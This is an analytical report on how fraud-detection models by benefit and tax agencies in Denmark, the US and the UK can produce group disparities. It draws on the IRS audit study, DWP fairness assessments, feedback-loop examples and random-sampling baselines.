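A useful detector concentrates wrongdoers in the flagged set, but the concentration may differ between groups. Suppose the base rate of wrongdoing is 5% in both groups, but 30% of flagged cases in group A involve wrongdoing, compared with 5% in group B, where the detector does no better than chance. An analyst who treated the flagged cases as a representative sample would conclude that group A was six times as prone to wrongdoing. A model trained on those cases could learn the same error, and the next round of checks would focus on group A.

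The distortion is the same for both groups only if the ratio of precision to base rate is the same in each. To check that, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of each group as well as the flagged cases.

### Fair for each group, unfair where groups overlap

Another kind of repair sets two networks against each other. The detector it builds on, a one-class network, learns to place all records close to a central point and scores each entity by its distance from that point. Zhang and Davidson added a classifier that tries to work out each person's group from the network's internal version of their record. Training minimises:

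distance from the centre − the classifier's error

The network therefore does better when the classifier fails. If the network removes all information about group membership, the distances can't depend on the group. Shekhar and colleagues object that this kind of training is unstable and, like FairLOF, does nothing to prevent laziness.

*Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (Davidson and Ravi, 2025) tested how the method treats people who belong to two or three groups at once. The study applied it to 50,000 celebrity photos annotated with 40 characteristics, which were converted into 68 yes-or-no groups. It found no sign of disparate impact for any single group. It then checked combinations of groups, and counted one as unfairly treated if its balance between flagged and unflagged people was more than 20% away from the ideal.

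| Combinations checked | Unfair with the ordinary detector | Unfair with the "fair" detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,560 pairs | 39% | 48% |
| 59,280 triples | 49% | 64% |

The repair made matters worse, and the most extreme pairs included Black men, Asian men and Hispanic men. Davidson and Ravi also considered an agency that gives the highest-scoring tenth of flagged people ten times as much scrutiny as the lowest-scoring tenth. On that measure, the share of unfairly treated pairs rose from 37% to 59%.

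A fairness penalty that compares only men with women and Black people with white people can miss disparities between groups defined by both race and sex. Suppose a detector scores 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, and flags 20 of the Black men and 20 of the white women. The flag rate is then 10% for men, women, Black people and white people alike, but it is 20% for Black men and zero for Black women.

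Discrimination law is unlikely to cover some of the celebrity combinations, since the annotations include glasses, goatees and bushy eyebrows. Many triples must also be rare enough to miss the 20% limit by chance. But chance also affects the ordinary detector, so it doesn't readily explain why the one designed to be fair did worse. Adding a penalty for every combination is impractical, because 40 yes-or-no characteristics have over a trillion possible combinations.

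### Recent work on finding minorities through outlier scores

*FairNet* (2025) gives direct evidence that an outlier score can be a proxy for group membership, because it uses the score as one. FairNet corrects an image classifier that serves some groups worse than others. When a dataset has no group labels, it uses local outlier factor to pick out likely minority members and adjusts its predictions for them. On celebrity photos, it found 74.2% of the minority cases and wrongly picked out 7.7% of the others. The correction raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 77.9% to 81.9%. A fraud office that used the same kind of score to choose whom to investigate might be selecting minorities without knowing it, although records of income and housing may reveal less about group membership than photographs do.

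*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a penalty, added to the training loss, to counter an autoencoder's tendency to fit the majority best. The penalty is the difference between two groups' errors divided by their sum, so it is zero if the model fits both equally well and 0.5 if one group's error is three times the other's. The paper illustrates this with what it presents as a toy example, using US data on defendants under and over 25. The aim is equal detection accuracy for both age groups rather than equal flag rates, so the penalty might suit an agency that expects base rates to differ.

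It is also difficult to check whether these repairs have worked, because most fairness measures require confirmed outcomes and outlier detectors are popular mainly where those are missing. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes auditing unsupervised methods without labels as still underexplored.

### Denmark's search for unusual households and foreign ties

Udbetaling Danmark, Denmark's benefit agency, has used this kind of reasoning nationwide. It combines government registers on residence, family, housing, work, income, health and education, and its models produce a list of people whose benefits look questionable. According to documents that Amnesty International obtained for its 2024 report, several models search for "statistical outliers" in household size, household composition and signs of cohabitation. Danish law does not define an unusual living arrangement, so what counts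 as unusual depends largely on how most other recipients live.

In the simulations, isolation forests tend to over-flag groups that are small or thinly spread. The "Really Single" model's inputs include how long someone has lived in the country. If most recipients have lived in Denmark all their lives, recent arrivals will be thinly spread along that variable, and a few random cuts will often separate them. The model may therefore over-flag recent arrivals, though this is only a prediction from simulated data.

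Another model, "Model Abroad", gives each recipient a score for the strength of their ties to each foreign country. The agency is concerned that some people keep collecting benefits after moving abroad without telling it. The agency has data on foreign residence, travel in and out of Denmark, property and vehicles abroad, marital status and number of children. It prioritizes people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The documents describe this as a way to refine the search and indicate that the agency does not use foreign ties directly to identify fraud. Amnesty replies that the score is an indicator of fraud in practice, since it helps determine who gets investigated.

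"Medium" and "strong" foreign ties are defined relative to other recipients. A woman who visits her parents in Turkey every summer could be rated as having strong ties because most recipients have hardly any. Some of the data are relevant to the suspected wrongdoing, since someone who left Denmark and has no recorded return may well be living elsewhere. Giving priority to people with ties outside the EEA is harder to justify. One possible reason is that EU rules let people keep some benefits when they move within the EEA, but this priority also concentrates the checks on people with non-European backgrounds. Amnesty considers this direct discrimination on grounds of nationality, ethnicity and migration status, and wants a legal ban on using citizenship, foreign ties or proxies for them in fraud scores.

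Amnesty sent its findings to the agency in October 2024. The agency rejected the claim that its models amount to social scoring, which EU law prohibits. It replied that its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and lawful, and help ensure people receive the correct benefits. According to Amnesty, the agency provided no detailed evidence or independent assessment to support this.

Amnesty's evidence is strong on how the models are designed but weak on their effects, because the agency refused every request for data that would have allowed tests for bias. The agency could run such tests itself without collecting new data, because the registers it combines already include each recipient's citizenship and place of birth.

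## How the choice of target changes who is flagged

A score trained on checked cases, unlike an outlier detector, ranks records by a target its designers chose. A tax office might target any error, the largest unpaid sums, or one kind of error, such as a credit claimed by someone who isn't entitled to it. These are all real problems that a score can be good at finding, but if groups tend to make different kinds of errors, the choice of target can decide which group gets most of the flags.

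The best evidence comes from US income tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, using two methods that probably bracket the true gap. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

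### How much of the gap comes from claiming a credit

Most of the gap involves the earned income tax credit, which adds to the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is *refundable*, so if it exceeds the tax a worker owes, the government pays the worker the difference. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it for 2014. The maximum was $6,143, for a family with three or more children.

| Audit rates, 2014 returns | Black taxpayers | Everyone else | Ratio |
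|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% | 2.9–4.7 |
| People who claimed the credit | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% | 2.9–4.4 |
| People who did not | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% | 1.3–1.6 |

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others (32–41%, compared with 16–17%), and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. In the study's preferred calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Another 70–73% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, and the rest comes from people who don't claim the credit. The split depends on which group serves as the reference point, and in other versions of the calculation, unequal audit rates among claimants explain 32% to 83% of the gap.

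Family circumstances and income don't explain most of the difference among claimants either. When Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants with similar incomes, family types and use of tax preparers, the racial gap in audit rates fell from 1.96 to 1.42 percentage points on the lower estimate. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts, in every band of underpayment.

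Officials are unlikely to have singled out Black claimants deliberately, because race was not an input and the selection was largely automatic. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants. It combines fixed rules with risk scores to check whether people are entitled to the credits they claim.

### Four targets, tried on the same returns

The IRS keeps its selection formulas secret, so Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways to select credit claimants for audit. They used nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and checked almost line by line. Because these checks showed how much tax each person owed, the researchers could work out what audits under any selection rule would have found. Each simulated rule ranked the credit claimants in this sample and selected the top 1.45%, the share that the IRS actually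 audited.

The first rule assumed perfect knowledge of underpayments and selected the returns with the largest ones. No tax office could do this, but it shows who would be audited if selection depended only on the amount underpaid. The rule selected 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others, whereas real audits selected Black claimants at the higher rate. It found an average underpayment of $22,578 per audit.

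The second rule used predicted dollars owed, estimated by a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The model used largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns, and did not use race, sex, age or location. This rule found less than half as much underpayment per audit as the first, but it too selected Black claimants less often than others. In the 2023 version of the study, it still found twice as much underpayment as the IRS's actual audits, according to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing.

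Another pair of rules counted only overclaimed refundable credits: the earned income credit, a credit for children and one for students. The rule that used the true overclaims selected Black claimants nearly twice as often as others. Using predicted overclaims instead raised the ratio to 2.6, close to the 2.9 in the IRS's actual audits.

| Rule | Black claimants selected | Others selected | Average underpayment found | Selected returns with any underpayment |
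|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest underpayment, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 100% |
| Largest underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 90% |
| Largest credit overclaim, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 100% |
| Largest credit overclaim, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 89% |

For both prediction rules, about nine in ten selected returns contain some underpayment. But compared with other claimants, Black claimants are selected 2.6 times as often by one rule and about a quarter as often by the other.

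The results for the predicted-overclaims rule also suggest that the IRS was looking for overclaimed credits. The rule produced audit rates close to the real ones, and public documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits. The IRS's audits were also concentrated much more on returns with high predicted overclaims than on those with high predicted underpayments overall.

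The researchers also tested a yes-or-no target, the probability that someone had underpaid by at least $100. According to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, a Stanford research institute's account of the 2023 version, this rule selected more Black taxpayers, as the IRS did, so it looked like a possible cause of the disparity. In the 2024 version, switching from predicted dollars to predicted probability moved audits towards Black claimants for underpayments of all kinds, but away from them for credit overclaims. This choice of target matters, but it probably doesn't explain the IRS's disparity. A probability rule should also find less money than a good dollar rule, because it counts a $200 error the same as a $20,000 one.

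### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns from each of two groups and can check 200 in total. Some returns have a doubtful claim for a child, and half of these are wrong by $2,000 each. Others report income from a small business, and a fifth of these are wrong by $10,000 each. All the remaining returns are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
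| Returns with a doubtful child claim | 50 | 150 |
| Returns with business income | 150 | 50 |
| Expected number of errors | 55 | 85 |
| Expected underpayment | $350,000 | $250,000 |

If the office ranks returns by the probability of an error, it will check all 200 child claims, find about 100 errors and recover $200,000. It will flag 15% of group B and 5% of group A. If it ranks them by expected dollars, it will check the 200 business returns instead, because checking one recovers $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for a child claim. It will find only about 40 errors but recover $400,000, and it will flag 15% of group A and 5% of group B. Both disparities arise because the groups make different kinds of errors. Better data or a better model wouldn't remove them, because the office already knows the exact odds for every return.

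The real returns follow a similar pattern. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. They did not study the reasons, but they think lower marriage rates probably contribute. The rules do not let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

About 2.0% of other claimants hid enough business income to be in the top tenth of such cases, compared with 1.0% of Black claimants. Some of these people earned far too much to qualify for the credit but hid so much income that they appeared eligible. An overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden business income has no such limit, so a rule that ranks returns by total underpayment will tend to put returns with hidden business income at the top. Among returns selected with perfect knowledge of misreporting,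 86% had underreported business income under this rule, compared with 27% under the overclaims rule.

The target accounts for only part of the disparity among claimants. A perfectly accurate search for overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and these records lacked the father's social security number for 54% of Black claimants' returns with children, compared with 37% of others'. Valid claims by Black fathers are therefore harder to verify. The gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In the 2023 version of the study, the IRS audited 7.7% of the Black men in this group and 3.5% of the others.

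The researchers greatly reduced the gap without changing the target. They removed six inputs strongly associated with race and retrained the overclaims model, which still found about as much underpayment. The IRS uses its own model, so removing the same inputs might not have the same effect there.

### Why cheap audits favour the credit target

The IRS carried out 94% of its audits of credit claimants by post. In these audits, it writes to ask for documents, such as proof that a child lives with the taxpayer, and normally refuses the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply. The researchers estimated that an audit cost about $23 in staff time for a claimant without substantial business income and about $370 for a claimant with it, because auditing business income takes longer and needs more experienced staff.

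In the invented example, suppose a child claim costs $25 to check and a business return costs $375. Checking all 200 child claims would cost $5,000 and recover $200,000. The same $5,000 would cover only 13 business returns and recover about $26,000. Business returns are therefore the better choice if the number of audits is fixed, but not if the budget is.

In the study by Elzayn and colleagues, changing the target from credit overclaims to total underpayment would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. That implies an average cost of roughly $345 per audit instead of $33. Each audit would find about $4,200 more, far more than the extra cost, and the researchers conclude that reducing the disparity needn't conflict with efficient enforcement. But each dollar spent on staff time would yield only about $30, compared with about $180 under the credit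 target. If the IRS did fewer audits, it could choose only the most promising returns and raise that yield, though probably not to $180. The researchers' conclusion therefore depends on the IRS having a bigger budget or finding cheaper ways to check business income.

In another simulation, the IRS changed the target but kept its existing division of audits between business and non-business returns. This rule selected more Black claimants than an unrestricted search for total underpayment, but fewer than the credit rules.

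The IRS's measure of success also favoured audits by post. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the main measure for the Dependent Database was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra money. An audit that recovers $300 counts as much as one that recovers $30,000. The IRS also counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer never replies and loses the credit, even though the claim may have been valid. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who tend not to answer letters.

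### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023, four months after the study first appeared, the IRS commissioner acknowledged racial disparities in the selection of earned income tax credit (EITC) claimants for audit. LA Focus' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers* included a statement about work on a possible change of target, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". In September 2023, the commissioner told members of Congress that early tests of changes to the selection process pointed to a better return on audits and smaller disparities.

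The Treasury's inspector general (TIGTA) reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 in the year to September 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, and moved staff to other work. This spared many Black claimants an audit. It would not by itself change the ratio between the audit rates of Black claimants and others, because halving both rates leaves the ratio the same.

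The IRS also introduced a new scoring model for returns filed in 2024 and planned two trials of machine learning. One keeps the old target, people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and is meant to identify them more accurately. The other selects credit claimants with suspicious business expenses and checks them by post. It tests whether auditing more complex returns could bring in more money with a smaller disparity, and it might also make those audits cheaper. The IRS expected preliminary results from this second trial in June 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published results from either.

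The IRS had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing numbers. This helped considerably with mothers, but large gaps remained for fathers, and they were larger for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Its managers said the aim was to select people solely on their risk of noncompliance, and that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar chances of an audit. But that aim leaves open which target to use, because a parent who wrongly claims a $3,000 credit and a business owner who hides $3,000 in tax are equally noncompliant under one target, while the business owner barely counts under the other.

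GAO recommended that the IRS also judge its selection system by measures such as the revenue it protects, which would give more weight to larger findings. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations and reported some progress, but GAO still listed them all as open after the IRS's updates in January 2025.

Costlier audits have since become harder to staff. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year. Middle-income earners are now the least likely to be audited, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

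### When cost stood in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that an unsuitable target can produce a racial disparity in a score that helped decide which US patients should get extra care. The designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the score to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost is easy to measure and usually rises with illness, but it understates illness in any group that receives less treatment for the same condition. If two patients are equally ill and one has had $4,000 of care and the other $8,000, a score based on cost will tend to rank the first as healthier.

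In this case a high score was an advantage, so the disparity meant Black patients missed out on help. The remedy was easier to justify than in the tax case. Extra care was meant for sick patients, so a better measure of illness than cost would have served the designers' own purpose. Credit overclaims, by contrast, are a real form of underpayment that a government may reasonably want to stop.

### Whether the target is a legitimate policy choice

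A defender of the IRS could argue that elected governments are entitled to decide which errors matter most. Overclaims are common. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports an improper payment rate of 26.5% for refundable credits in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. Many of these payments are honest mistakes, but the government still loses the money. The IRS conducted about two-thirds of its audits of claimants before paying the refund, when it could stop a wrong payment instead of recovering it later. The researchers acknowledge that their simulations leave out deterrence and several practical constraints. Black claimants also overclaim more often on average, so even a perfect search for overclaims would select them at a higher rate.

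These are good reasons to keep credit overclaims as one target among others, but they don't show that the IRS had no alternative. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaims ahead of other underpayments. The IRS must measure improper payments and have a strategy for reducing them, but Procedurally Taxing notes that the strategy could rely on education or warning letters instead of audits. The blog also argues that a dollar lost to an overclaimed credit is the same as a dollar lost to hidden income. A Treasury advisory body, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), found that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms.

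If people chose the target, the IRS can't defend the disparity just by showing that its score is accurate or ignores race. It has to explain why stopping overclaims is worth auditing Black claimants about three times as often as others, and why audits are a better way to stop them than the alternatives. It would still need a separate defence for part of the disparity, because a perfect search for overclaims would produce only about half of the observed gap in percentage points.

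The IRS would also have to defend a switch to targeting total underpayment. Under the predicted-dollars rule, it would audit other claimants 3.8 times as often as Black claimants, a larger disparity than the lower estimate of the current one. If the IRS knew exactly who owed the most, the ratio would be 2.2, so much of that disparity would also come from prediction errors. The IRS could argue that this rule finds more money per audit and focuses audits on people who hide large incomes. But anyone who thinks audit rates should be equal across racial groups would have to object to both targets.

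## What human reviewers and past investigations add to the disparity

The IRS researchers could compare targets fairly because they had randomly selected returns. Most agencies mainly have records of people they already suspected. An agency records wrongdoing only where someone has looked for it, so a group that is checked more often will have more recorded cases, even if its members break the rules no more often than anyone else. A score trained on those records will then direct investigators back to the same group.

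### One loop in numbers

Suppose a benefit agency has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. The agency can make 1,000 checks a year. In the first year, because of a tip or an old habit, it checks 300 people in group A and 700 in group B, choosing at random within each group. It finds 30 errors in A and 70 in B. Whom it checks next depends on how it uses those results.

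| | Checks in A | Checks in B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 700 | 30 | 70 |
| Year 2, if checks follow the number of errors found | 300 | 700 | 30 | 70 |
| Year 2, if 100 checks move to the group with more errors found | 200 | 800 | 20 | 80 |
| Year 2, if checks follow errors found per check | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

If the agency allots checks by the number of errors found, the imbalance never shrinks, because that number depends on how many checks the agency made as well as how many errors there were. If it moves another 100 checks each year to the group with more recorded errors, by year 4 it will check nobody in group A and have no new data that could show it was wrong.

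Allotting checks by the number of errors also goes wrong if the groups really differ, because a small difference in error rates would eventually send nearly all the checks to one group. If group A's error rate were 12% instead of 10%, group B's share of the checks would fall every year, from 70% at the start to about 6% after 20 years.

The agency can correct the mistake by allocating checks according to the *hit rate*, the number of errors found per check. The hit rate is 10% in both groups, so the agency splits its checks evenly the following year. Chance will shift the measured rates a little (with 300 checks, typically by 1.7 percentage points either way), but these shifts don't build up because each year's rates come from new checks.

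The agency faces the same choice when it trains a model. If it counts every unchecked claim as correct, its records will show an error rate of 0.3% in group A and 0.7% in group B. The model will then give weight to proxies for group B, and it will look accurate if the agency tests it on the same records. The agency can avoid this by training only on the 1,000 people it checked.

Comparing hit rates works here because the checks were random within each group. Investigators normally start with the most suspicious-looking claims, which can make hit rates misleading. Suppose 500 people in each group have suspicious-looking records, and 30% of those people have an error. All 300 checks in group A go to such people, so the hit rate is 30%. In group B, the agency checks all 500 and then 200 ordinary claims, which lowers the hit rate to 24%. Group A looks riskier, though the base rate is 10% in both.

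### What a reviewer can and can't correct

Human review can't remove the disparity in who is flagged, because reviewers see only the cases that reach them. Agencies often respond to such criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and a competent reviewer would have stopped most of the false accusations that Michigan's automated system produced. But even if every reviewer in the example were infallible, the agency would still catch 7% of the people with errors in group B and 3% of those in group A. It would also check 630 people with correct claims in group B and 270 in group A.

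Real reviewers also respond to scores in ways that are hard to predict. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A model used 460 variables to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. The chance of removal was 35% at a score of 20 and under 5% at scores below 9. The county randomly decided which teams could see the score, and those teams looked at it only after discussing the case.

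The transcripts cover 207 reports, with and without scores. The caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and found those in the middle of the range useless. When a score contradicted them, they usually discounted it, saying that the model put too much weight on a family's history or left out the details of the new report. This was often a fair point, since the model did not use the new report at all. But they also speculated about the model without knowing much about it. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the model had no such data.

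Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times in favor of an investigation. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with the decisions. The study covered one county soon after it started using the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

Other caseworkers have paid more attention to risk scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County in the US. When supervisors could see a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment reports fell, so following the score does not seem to have been a mistake. The researchers found no evidence that showing supervisors the score widened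 racial disparities. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% across 121 US counties after agencies adopted risk scores, mainly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children.

These results count against the idea that a score always makes human decisions less equal. They are weaker evidence about fraud checks, because in child welfare someone outside the agency first reports the family. In a fraud office, the score often determines which files a reviewer opens, so a reviewer who ignores it still reviews the cases it selected. Reviewers can also increase disparity without deferring to a score, as DUO's officials did when their own selection roughly tripled the disparity in the points table.

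### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies heavily on the argument that its staff make the decisions. Applicants for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance to pay their bills until the first payment arrives. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. After fraudsters exploited the online application system in its early days, DWP began using a machine learning model in 2021–22 to flag suspicious requests.

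DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests, and its training data included fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Earlier suspicion may therefore have influenced what the model learned. Amsterdam took the same risk when it trained a welfare score on past investigations.

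A DWP employee reviews each flagged request before any money goes out and decides whether to pay. DWP has taken more care over this step than DUO did. The reviewer doesn't see the score and isn't told that the model flagged the case, and some cases come from a control group that includes requests the model rated low risk. This should keep reviewers from simply deferring to the model, but because they still read the claim, they can still be more suspicious of some claimants than others.

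DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups and counted a flag as correct if the reviewer refused the advance. In the table, 1 means the same likelihood as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
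| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 may be unreliable because people aged 66 or over made only 0.1% of the requests. The result for 55- to 65-year-olds is more informative. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and reviewers agreed with those flags much less often. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for older groups and said it would retrain it.

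Reviewers upheld flags on non-UK nationals about as often as flags on UK nationals. Fraudulent requests may have been more common among non-UK nationals, perhaps because, as DWP suggests, fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. Or reviewers may have been more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, which would make even wrong flags look correct. If the reviewers were right, the model flagged honest non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as honest UK nationals, or slightly more.

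DWP's test is too lenient in passing any group that has both fewer flags and fewer correct flags, as couples do. Flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants, which is almost as bad as the result for people over 65. A model that estimated couples' risk accurately would probably have flagged far fewer of them.

DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age, so it did not test sex, ethnicity, disability or combinations such as older women. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about protected characteristics, but fewer than 70% of flagged claimants had given a usable answer, so DWP did not use the data. DWP also states in the assessment that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act defines race to include it.

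DWP still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination, mainly because a person always decides. It added that honest claimants with flagged requests had a median delay of one day, that people could apply again, and that a refusal did not automatically end their claim for Universal Credit itself. These points limit the harm, but they don't justify making some groups wait more often. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and those cases matter most to somebody who needs the advance for food.

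### What DWP disclosed, and what it withheld

Much of this became public only under pressure. In December 2024 a minister refused to release the model's equality impact assessment, saying that publication would make the model less effective at controlling fraud, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee then criticised DWP for doing too little to understand the effects of machine learning, and that DWP promised to publish its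 analysis of bias.

Trendall (2026) notes in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the transparency record that followed leaves 17 fields blank. DWP withheld the amount of training data, how it collected the data and whether the data were representative, on the grounds that publication could help criminals. The list of variables may help fraudsters, but it is harder to see how knowing whether the training data were representative would.

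In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. He credited other controls with preventing much more fraud. The figure weakens the argument that the model's benefits justify the disparities, though the model may also deter some fraudsters. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the committee DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

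*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP showed it confidential information that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". But DWP's figures show that the model still flagged non-UK nationals more often, so the absence of nationality from the model is poor evidence for the IMA's conclusion about EU citizens. That conclusion could still be right, because the IMA also considered other safeguards and the published figures don't separate EU citizens from other foreigners.

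In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were correct, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use these models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to staff who decide on payment, but it does not answer the question about protected groups. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November DWP was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions.

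### What random checks can tell an agency

An agency can break the loop by checking some people at random. The share of these checks that finds an error estimates the base rate, and if the agency knows each person's group, it can estimate the base rate for each group. It can then compare the score's hit rate with the base rate.

DWP makes this comparison for advances. It combines a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk "in equal proportions" with a random sample of those rated high risk. The model's flags are 2.9 times as likely to lead to a refusal as requests in the combined sample. DWP presumably means that it samples the same share of each group, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half of the combined sample were high risk. The ratio alone doesn't determine how often the flags are right. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flags would be correct,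 and if 7% were fraudulent, about 20% would be.

Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP does have such a programme for most of its benefits. In 2024–25 it drew a random sample of about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of the total, and asked claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. Such sampling covers 91% of benefit spending (National Audit Office, *Report on Accounts*, 2026).

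A baseline is useful only if it measures the same thing as the targeted checks. DWP also reviews Universal Credit claims that it considers at risk of being wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that these reviews found errors in 20% of the claims checked in 2024–25, fewer than DWP had expected. That figure isn't comparable with the 9.7% overpayment rate for Universal Credit that year, which is a share of the money spent rather than of the claims. Assessing how well the reviews are targeted requires the share of randomly chosen claims that contain an error.

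Random checks cost money and find fewer errors than targeted ones. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 targeted checks a year and finds errors in 30% of them, while 10% of all claims contain errors. If it made 1,000 of those checks at random instead, it would find about 100 errors with them rather than up to 300. It would also check about 900 people with correct claims who had done nothing to prompt it.

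A sample of about 1,000 claimants gives only a rough estimate of the error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, about 50 of its members will be in the sample, and if five of them have an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. To reliably distinguish a 12% error rate in one group from a 10% rate in another, the agency would need to check about 3,800 people in each. It can combine samples from several years, or it can sample more people from small groups, which requires knowing who belongs to them.

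Amnesty International objects that even a random sample does not give an agency ground truth for building profiles. This objection has considerable merit, because the sample records officials' judgements. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects that the claimant meant to deceive. It also blames claimants for some mistakes about income from other benefits. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that DWP already had that income in its own records and should call these official errors. A model trained on DWP's labels could therefore associate receiving several benefits with carelessness by claimants, when DWP was at fault. Similarly, if officials distrust foreign documents, they will find more "errors" among migrants even in a fairly drawn sample.

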